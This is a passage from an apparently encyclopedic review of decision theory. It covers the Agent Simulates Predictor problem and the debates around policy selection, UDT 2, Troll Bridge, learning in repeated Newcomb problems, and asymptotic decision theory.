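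Richard Ngo later proposed letting the agent choose the moment. It would run the inductor to *f*(*f*(*n*)), use those beliefs to decide how to use the market at *f*(*n*), and use that market to choose the policy. In the example above, the agent would use its beliefs at stage 4 to decide how to use the market at stage 20. Martín Soto replied that each extra level gives more protection from harmful knowledge but bases the first decision on a less informed market. He thought the difficulty had no general solution, because an early market may have updated on too little information and a later one on too much. To know where to stop, the agent must already know which information to use. Unless it is lucky in its starting beliefs, learning this may take the thinking it was trying to put off.

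According to Soto's argument, no single rule works for every problem, but some rules may still work in the problems an agent is likely to meet. In the example with the million-step predictor, the agent could decide at any point between about 1,000 and 100,000 steps. Demski likewise preferred to look for rules that match human intuitions about what an agent should not update on.

### UDT 2 and Mennen's algorithm

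Wei Dai's UDT 2 lets the agent choose how long the early stage lasts. When Paul Christiano asked how policy selection differed from UDT 2, Demski answered that only policy selection has a precise definition, and that he knew of no problem that policy selection gets right and UDT 2 should get wrong. An agent that uses policy selection can also adopt the policy of thinking longer before it really decides, which gives it much of UDT 2's flexibility.

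Being able to wait helps an agent only if it knows when to wait. Demski points out that a UDT 2 agent will settle on a policy too soon unless its early beliefs include a good estimate of how unreliable they are. In ASP, the agent must also believe early on that it shouldn't wait too long. Nobody has proved that a UDT 2 agent one-boxes in ASP, and to prove it, someone would first have to state the theory exactly.

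Alex Mennen's algorithm is meant for the version of ASP in which the predictor has stronger axioms than the agent. The agent cannot prove that these axioms are consistent, but it can assign a probability to their consistency. It calculates its expected payoff conditional on each act, early enough for the predictor to follow the calculation. If the agent thinks the predictor's axioms are probably consistent, it should expect the prediction to match its choice, and so it should take one box.

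A commenter asked for a proof that it would, and Mennen had none. The difficulty is what the agent would infer from taking both boxes. Suppose the agent is nearly certain that it will one-box. If it then took both boxes, it would infer that either it had made a mistake or the predictor's axioms were inconsistent. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, including that the agent will one-box, so a predictor that looks for this proof first would fill the box whatever the agent did.

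Let *s* be the agent's probability that it slips and finds the box empty, and let *i* be its probability that it two-boxes because the axioms are inconsistent and finds the box full. Then two-boxing has an expected payoff of

$1,000,000 × *i* / (*i* + *s*) + $1,000,

while one-boxing pays at most $1,000,000. Two-boxing looks better whenever *i* is more than 999 times *s*. If *i* is one in a million, the agent two-boxes once it puts the chance of a slip below about one in a billion. A predictor whose axioms are in fact consistent can foresee this and leave the box empty.

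The algorithm therefore seems to work only for an agent that has some doubt about its own reliability. Mennen thought this would be disastrous in problems with a series of decisions, where an agent has to rely on what it will do later. He wanted to replace the conditional expectations with something closer to a counterfactual but could not define it coherently.

In another variant, the agent must provide a correct simulation of the predictor along with its choice, so it cannot simply stop thinking. Mennen suggested splitting the output so that the agent chooses the box early and leaves the simulation to a later subroutine that is easy to reason about. He had no good answer for a case where the simulation serves as a key.

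### Results that leave ASP unsolved

*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* contains a proof that an agent one-boxes, but that agent cannot compute the forecast. The agent that can compute it is a separate program, which provably two-boxes. Neither program becomes the other by thinking longer.

Policy selection is meant to combine the advantages of both agents in one. Its early stage resembles the agent that trusts the predictor but cannot simulate it, and its later stage can simulate the predictor. The theorem about the trusting agent doesn't carry over, because a short run of a logical inductor provides no proof that the predictor is reliable.

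*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies a different kind of early decision, the order in which a proof-based agent looks for payoffs. The agent has an oracle that reveals whether Peano arithmetic proves a given statement. For each act, it checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then performs the act with the highest recorded payoff.

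The order in which an agent checks payoffs matters because, if it can prove it will not perform an act, it can also prove that the act has any payoff at all. It therefore records the first payoff it checks. If it checks low payoffs first, a self-fulfilling proof can lead it to reject the better act, as happens to the agent that gets 5 when it could have had 10.

Benson-Tilsen proves that an agent can guarantee itself the best payoff in every problem of this sort only by starting each search at the highest possible payoff, or at infinity. If the agent proved that it would reject some act, that act would then look as good as possible, and the agent would perform it after all. Sound axioms prove nothing false, so no such proof exists. Nesov's rule, that an agent should perform any act it can prove it won't perform, has the same effect.

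This theorem does not apply to one-boxing in ASP, because it assumes that any two agents that perform the same act get the same payoff, and a weak predictor in ASP may fail to recognise some one-boxers. The agents in the exact model of ASP also start their search with the highest payoff, but the one that can compute the forecast still gets $1,000. A good search order keeps the agent from proving too much about its own act, but not from proving what is in the box. Benson-Tilsen was uneasy about a method that relies on "crippling one's own self-knowledge", and took this as a reason to study agents that have not yet worked out all the consequences of their beliefs.

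### What a bad policy costs

In ASP alone, an agent risks very little by deciding early, because an agent that simulates the predictor gets only $1,000. If an early stage picks one-boxing even one time in ten, and two-boxing otherwise, the agent averages $100,900 against a predictor that can predict the choice. In other problems, though, deciding early may commit the agent to an act that a little more thought would have ruled out.

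A policy takes the later market as input, so it need not fix the act in advance. For example, the policy can be to perform whichever act the later market rates highest. This works well for choosing between two medicines, but it is the wrong policy for ASP because it turns the agent back into the simulating agent. So when the agent chooses its policy early, it needs to know little more than when later knowledge should guide the act.

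Most useful policies let later knowledge change the agent's choice only in some cases. For example, an agent might one-box unless it later discovers that the million is counterfeit. This exception protects it from a worthless prize, but the predictor now has to work out whether the exception will apply. If the predictor lacks the computing power to do so, and fills the box only when it is sure the agent will one-box, the box stays empty and the agent gets nothing by one-boxing. An exception is therefore safe only if the predictor can work out whether it will apply.

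*Predictable Exploration*, a forerunner of policy selection, suggests keeping policies small. It predicts that much of the benefit will come from rules about a few key beliefs, though it is unclear how to pick them.

An early choice can also leave the agent with a policy it would later like to replace. Demski thought that an agent with a good enough policy would rarely need to rewrite itself. If another policy that runs about as fast would do better, the agent can work out what that policy recommends and do the same. But this helps only if the original policy lets the agent consider alternatives, and a policy chosen with little knowledge might not. He would have preferred a method that lets an agent keep thinking about its policy without losing the benefits of choosing early.

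### A case that deciding early does not fix

An agent can avoid a harmful fact by deciding before it learns that fact. In the Troll Bridge problem, which Demski credits mainly to a colleague named Sam, the harmful fact is a proof about the agent's own choice. Demski argues that the agent will eventually find this proof however early it decides. The agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing safely. If it crosses because it is exploring at random, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The best policy is to cross whenever it isn't exploring.

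The argument against crossing runs as follows:

1. Suppose the early market contains a proof that crossing pays 0.
2. A market that respects the proof will rate crossing below staying, so the agent will cross only when exploring.
3. If the agent crosses, it is therefore exploring, the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does pay 0.
4. So if the statement "crossing pays 0" is provable, it is true.
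5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

The agent then stays where it is except when exploring, and gets 5 when it could have had 10. A slower-growing *f* delays the discovery of the proof but doesn't prevent it, because *f* keeps growing.

Demski had not checked every step, and Christiano doubted the argument. Christiano asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth was convinced that crossing was good. Demski replied that this trader would lose its money at once in a market where the price of a statement jumps to 1 as soon as somebody proves it. He said the argument might fail in a market where the price moves quickly towards 1 instead of jumping there, but he would be surprised if it did.

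### Choosing what to learn from

By 2019 Demski doubted the aim itself. An agent can never lose by having the chance to decide early if one of its options is to decide later. But a policy is more complicated to choose than an act, and the earlier the agent chooses, the less able it is to choose well. When several agents reason this way, they enter a commitment race, which he described as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". He still thought it wise to be updateless about observations. Being updateless about mathematical facts no longer seemed to make sense to him, although he was uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

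*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) argues that an agent's starting beliefs determine which later information it should let affect its acts, and that no rule independent of those beliefs can settle the matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, then react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that his worry was about the reaction. If an agent lets its acts depend on new information, it can respond to surprises, but others can sometimes exploit the dependence. Before it has the information it needs to choose well, the agent must decide whether to risk being exploited or risk failing to respond to a surprise.

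ASP gives some support to Yudkowsky's point, since an agent with the right policy can compute the forecast without harm. It also gives some support to Soto's, since the agent is safe only because its early beliefs about predictors happened to be right.

Open-minded updatelessness is a proposed fix in which the agent looks for partial commitments that seem likely to do more good than harm, given what it currently understands about games. Soto thought this did not remove the trade-off.

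Another commenter on Soto's essay proposed an agent that updates on everything it computes, including mathematical facts, and stays updateless only about what it observes. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and commitment races would have a natural end. This agent is close to ordinary UDT and would still get $1,000 in ASP. The commenter accepted such losses because they expected such situations to be rare, and suggested that an agent that often faced them could bind itself in another way, such as by building a different agent to act for it.

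Soto answered that the agent would have to bind itself this way before it had thought much, so it might choose badly. He also doubted that anyone can cleanly separate computation from observation. Drescher had raised this difficulty with his example of a theorem prover that displays its result on a screen.

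## Can an agent learn to be predictable?

Deciding early helps an agent only if its early beliefs about predictors are good enough, and Soto feared that this would be a matter of luck. An agent that faces the same predictor many times can instead learn how its choices affect what it finds in the boxes. If the predictor learns too, the agent has an ordinary reason to take one box, because doing so changes what the predictor will expect next time.

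### Giving up $1,000 for the next round

Suppose the predictor always expects the agent to repeat its last choice. The agent can still work out the forecast before each round. Two-boxing still pays $1,000 more in that round, but it leaves the opaque box empty in the next one.

How much this matters depends on the agent's discount factor γ, the value it places now on a dollar received one round later. One-boxing costs $1,000 now and adds $1,000,000 to the next round, so it pays when γ × 1,000,000 > 1,000, or γ > 0.001. The threshold for *g* in the single problem is also 0.001, but here today's choice causally affects a box that the predictor has yet to fill. A CDT agent therefore one-boxes too, and knowing today's forecast does no harm.

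An agent needs more patience when the predictor takes longer to respond to its choices. Suppose the predictor fills the box only after the agent has one-boxed *k* times in a row. An agent with no record that always one-boxes gets nothing for *k* rounds and then a million in every later round, which is worth γ*ᵏ* × 1,000,000 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Always two-boxing is worth 1,000 / (1 − γ), so one-boxing is better when γ*ᵏ* > 0.001.

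| Rounds of one-boxing the predictor requires | Discount factor above which one-boxing is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.501 |
| 100 | 0.933 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 |

Long gaps between rounds have a similar effect. If the agent values a dollar tomorrow at 99 cents today, and the predictor needs only one round of one-boxing, the agent should one-box if the rounds are at most 687 days apart and two-box otherwise.

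### What trial and error teaches

Finnveden (2019), in *Formalising decision theory is hard*, warned that knowing the right answers to the standard puzzles is only a first step, because no formal theory yet gives all of them. In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy, who studies decision theory using the mathematics of learning, objected to the usual approach of giving the agent a model of the predictor and then asking what the agent should do. She argued that a realistic agent would have to learn that model, normally over many rounds.

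Kosoy argued that in a repeated Newcomb's problem, any reinforcement learning algorithm ends up one-boxing. Such an algorithm tries different acts and learns to favour those that bring the most reward. Since one-boxing brings the million, the agent comes to believe that taking one box makes it appear, whether or not the boxes physically work that way.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, show that this depends on what the predictor predicts. If it forecasts each act with the same high accuracy, Kosoy's claim holds, because one-boxing brings the learner far more on average. But the paper mainly studies a predictor that knows only the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses, and cannot foresee how a random choice will turn out. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, this predictor fills the box with probability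 *p*. With the usual prizes:

- One-boxing brings *p* × $1,000,000 on average.
- Two-boxing brings *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 on average.

As with Demski's predictor that pays in proportion to its estimate, the best policy is to one-box every time. But a learner that estimates the average payoff of each act separately finds that two-boxing earns $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. It therefore two-boxes more often, which lowers *p* and reduces both averages. If its behavior settles, it two-boxes every time and gets $1,000 a round.

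Bell and colleagues prove a theorem about learners that estimate the value of each act and eventually almost always pick the act with the highest estimate. If such a learner's estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles down, it can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, one under which every act the agent takes is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, only constant two-boxing is ratifiable. Giving more weight to future rewards would not help the learner, because a single act doesn't change its policy, and the contents of the next box depend on that policy.

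The paper's motivating example is a trial in which a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving looks good. Once they learn that the car is always careful, they may cut in front of it. The trial missed this effect of a careful policy because it measured only the effect of individual careful acts.

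Even a learner that meets the theorem's conditions may never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he expects the agent to choose, so the agent's best policy is to pick each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always picks the city it currently rates higher, and occasionally tries the other, cannot converge to that policy. A learner that stops exploring can settle on one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but only because it no longer tests whether two-boxing would pay more.

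The same difficulty arises in repeated ASP if the agent explores at random. Suppose a weak predictor has learned that the agent nearly always takes one box, but can't foresee its rare experiments with two-boxing. In each experiment, the opaque box is full and the agent earns $1,001,000. So the agent switches to two-boxing, and the predictor learns to leave the opaque box empty. The agent now earns nothing when it experiments with one-boxing, so it has no evidence that switching back would help.

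A learner that rates whole policies avoids this trap because it compares the $1,000,000 a round from always one-boxing with the $1,000 from always two-boxing. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners converge to the policy with the highest expected payoff, as EDT calculates it, among those they consider. They also mention newer methods that estimate reward as a function of the policy, but are unsure how practical these methods are.

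### Is an impatient agent right to take both boxes?

In the comments on Finnveden's post, Demski asked Kosoy what her learning agents would do in a repeated ASP. He worried that they would two-box or never settle. An agent that takes two boxes is drawn to the hypothesis that one-boxing would bring the million, but once it takes one box, it is drawn to the hypothesis that it could take the extra $1,000 without losing the million.

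Kosoy replied that the answer depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor learns from past choices, the agent converges to one-boxing, and its greater computing power helps. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said the predictor in the ordinary Newcomb's problem has a computer big enough to simulate the player. The agent can't hold a complete model of such a predictor, because the predictor contains a complete model of the agent. But the agent's hypotheses can include a weak predictor, so the agent can learn that one-boxing for long enough will fill the box.

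Kosoy expected the agent to converge to two-boxing if the predictor analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices. She doubted that this version was fair. She joked that, at the extreme, a "weak predictor" could be a single line of code that always defects, with a comment that it does so because it knows you will.

Demski then considered an agent that discounts the future steeply. Suppose γ is 0.0005 and the predictor, which expects the agent to repeat its last choice, leaves the box empty in the first round. One-boxing in every round is worth about $500 to this agent, and two-boxing about $1,000. Kosoy concluded that the agent should two-box, because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later. If it could make a visible commitment, it would take both boxes this round and commit to one-boxing in the next.

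Demski accepted this when the predictor's first guess is fixed or random. But he had in mind a case where the agent and the predictor can read each other's source code and both think for a while before the first round. The predictor may then be right from the start, and a predictable one-boxer gets the million immediately. Steep discounting can't justify two-boxing here, because the two-boxer misses out on the million in the first round.

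Demski described the two-boxer's loss in terms of regret, which in learning theory is the difference between what an agent earned and what some alternative would have earned. If the alternative is to take one box while the forecasts stay the same, the two-boxer has no regret, because one-boxing would have earned $1,000 less. If the forecasts change with the strategy, its regret is $999,000 in the first round alone. He thought a proper definition of this second kind of regret would allow a learner to one-box, but he did not have such a definition.

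Kosoy objected that an agent far stronger than the predictor could simulate it and do the opposite of what it predicts, so it makes little sense to assume that the predictor will probably be right. Kosoy also argued that the agent would have to learn that first forecasts are reliable, perhaps by meeting many predictors in turn, and that it would then learn that one-boxing brings cooperation.

Demski answered the objection about doing the opposite by saying that the agent could defeat the predictor but has no particular reason to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. This holds when the forecast is "two boxes", but the agent earns an extra $1,000 by contradicting a forecast of "one box". The predictor can therefore rely on the agent to one-box only if the agent decides to do so before it can act on the forecast.

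Under Demski's proposal, an agent could learn to be predictable. He treated a decision as something an agent makes over a period of thinking, so it can commit early, while the predictor can still follow its thinking, as in policy selection. To learn when to commit early, the agent would spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller, randomly chosen problems, trying only to maximise its reward in each. It could still learn to decide early when being predictable increases its reward, and meeting many predictors during practice would give it some evidence about how reliable they are. Demski admitted that the agent might learn this too late, in which case it could probably do no better than two-box.

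### A known last round

An agent that knows which round is last has no later reward to protect in that round. Demski pointed out that a predictor can predict this, and that the problem then tends to spread back through the earlier rounds.

Suppose there are ten rounds and the agent doesn't discount. In round ten it will take both boxes. A predictor that can reason about the agent knows this and will leave the tenth box empty whatever happens in round nine. One-boxing in round nine therefore gains the agent nothing, so it takes both boxes there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The agent gets $10,000 in total, while a program that predictably takes one box gets $10,000,000.

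The gains unwind like this only because the predictor is clever enough. The agent would earn far more against a predictor that just expects it to repeat its previous choice. If the opaque box were empty in the first round, the agent would one-box nine times, two-box in the last round, and collect $9,001,000.

The unwinding also requires the agent to know in advance which round is the last. If each round has the same probability *c* of leading to another, a later round is always possible, and the discount factor γ is multiplied by *c*. Against the predictor that copies the last choice, one-boxing is then worthwhile when *c* × γ > 0.001.

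Kosoy answered that she is interested in agents that start out ignorant and have to learn. They need a long future that they care about, since otherwise they have no time to learn. This is a reasonable restriction on a theory of learning, but it excludes Drescher's original version of ASP, which consists of a single encounter.

### Learning to leave computing power unused

Kosoy also sketched how an agent could learn to limit its own computation. She used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, treating Newcomb's predictor as a player that cooperates if it expects cooperation. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state, including any random numbers the agent will use, and it already knows the rest of the agent's program. It then tries to simulate the agent, and succeeds unless the agent runs a program that needs more computation than the predictor can manage. If the simulation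 fails, the predictor might defect by default, which in Newcomb's problem means leaving the box empty.

Her agent uses incomplete hypotheses, which make claims about some parts of the world and leave others open. It judges each hypothesis by the payoff it could guarantee itself if the hypothesis were true. Two of them matter here, put in terms of the boxes:

- **"If I run no expensive programs and take one box, the box will be full."** This guarantees $1,000,000.
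- **"The forecast is a certain function of my state at the start of the round."** This guarantees only $1,000. It describes the predictor exactly but does not say what the agent's state will be, so the agent can count on nothing beyond the transparent box.

The agent follows the hypothesis with the better guarantee as long as experience continues to support it. It therefore avoids programs that require a lot of computation and takes one box. Even if it knows exactly how the predictor responds to each state, it makes the same choice. It has in effect learned to behave like the quick agent, though it can still compute more.

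The predictor has to see the agent's state, or its forecast could not reflect what the agent is about to do. The agent needs many rounds to learn that the box is empty after it runs programs that take a lot of computation and full after it runs programs that take little. It also has to discount the future lightly enough to make this exploration worthwhile. Kosoy adds that the agent's initial hypotheses must allow for the possibility that running a program has side effects on the world, and that this makes learning harder. An environment may also contain a trap, where a single mistake does damage that no later learning can repair.

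Her example fits the limited predictor but not Drescher's, which fills the box even for the patient one-boxer. Against Drescher's predictor, an agent that had learned to avoid every computationally demanding program would give up more than it needed to. It would only need to keep the result of a long calculation from changing its choice.

### Earlier rounds that happen only in thought

An agent that meets the predictor only once might still learn from similar problems that it works through in its head. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) uses the term "logical time" for the order in which pieces of reasoning depend on one another. For example, a chess player imagines moving her bishop, sees that she would lose, and makes a different move. The imagined game comes before the real one in logical time because her real move depends on the imagined game's outcome.

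On this picture, an agent forecasts what will happen in a decision problem by looking at similar problems that are small enough to work through. These smaller problems, which include the same problem with less thinking time for both sides, serve as earlier rounds. Two players in a single prisoner's dilemma could then use tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) note in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the dominant theories of rational choice assume an agent that can perform every relevant calculation. Such an agent would not need the smaller problems.

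This gives a weak predictor another way to forecast a strong agent. If the agent's choices settle into a reliable pattern across similar problems, a logical inductor that has run for only a short time can learn the pattern and use it to predict further choices. Demski notes that such a forecast can always be wrong, because only running the agent to the end can rule out a surprise.

Playing a series of real rounds gives the agent a reason to one-box, because the agent that gives up $1,000 collects the million later. If the earlier rounds are only smaller problems that the agent thinks about, today's choice might still affect forecasts in larger problems, but this agent may never receive the money from them. Demski observes that agents using logical inductors care only about their payoff from the current decision, and that this paradoxically gives them worse results even in that decision. They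 learn from the earlier rounds without considering how their own behaviour affects what the predictor learns.

Even an agent that did consider this would face a difficulty, because the folk theorem in game theory shows that repeated play can support almost any outcome, including near-constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Adding another level of repetition does not help to choose between these outcomes, since repeating a repeated game only produces another repeated game. A commenter also noted that two players might not agree on which imagined problems count as their shared past. In ASP, an agent could count only problems with weak predictors as earlier rounds, while its predictor might learn from a wider range of problems.

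Benson-Tilsen's *Index of some decision theory posts* summarises a related proposal for training logical inductors to predict what would follow from an act or a policy by looking at what happened to similar, "logically previous" agents.

### Copying whichever strategy does best

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) attempts to provide a complete decision procedure for problems of this kind. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes its two parts. The first is given the decision problem as a function, called an embedder, that maps each strategy to its expected payoff, and it chooses the strategy with the highest payoff. The second learns which embedder to use by discarding those that don't match reality and choosing the most optimistic of the rest.

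ADT solves ASP with the right embedder. When the agent plugs in "always take one box", the embedder also changes the forecast, and the payoff is $1,000,000. Plugging in "always take both" gives $1,000, so the agent takes one box. The reasoning is similar to Schwarz's suggestion that an agent should suppose itself to be a certain kind of agent. An ordinary agent based on logical inductors considers what would happen if only its own action changed. It takes both boxes because that would pay more on this occasion, and so ends up with less.

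The same method can fail badly in Chicken. Suppose two ADT agents play each other, and each uses an embedder in which the opponent learns to respond to whatever strategy the agent plugs in. "Always drive straight" seems best to each agent, because the imagined opponent learns to swerve. Both agents then drive straight and crash, so with the earlier payoffs for Chicken, each gets 0 instead of the 3 it expected.

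*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* considers two explanations. The first is that ADT wrongly assumes it can get another agent's reward by copying that agent's strategy. ADT succeeds in ASP because of this same assumption, so any fix would probably lose that success. The second explanation, which the post favours, is that ADT chose the wrong embedder. ADT tests each embedder by plugging in the ADT agent itself and checking that the result matches reality. The embedder in which the opponent yields passes this test. Two others that would avoid the crash also pass, but ADT picks the one with the highest predicted payoff. The post suggests testing each embedder with the strategy that the agent finally selects, which would show that this prediction is false.

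*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, a follow-up from October 2018, adds a stricter test that compares the payoff from plugging in an act with the payoff the agent expects to get, given that it performs that act. The post proves that, under several further conditions, the repaired agent's average shortfall against an agent that always picks the best option according to the true embedder shrinks towards zero.

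The value of this guarantee depends on the agent it uses for comparison. A commenter on the post points out that this agent would two-box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor could not foresee its random experiments, as in the repeated version of ASP with a weak predictor. The commenter also knew of no problem in which the repaired theory did better than an ordinary agent based on logical inductors, the kind of agent that ADT had originally outperformed in ASP.
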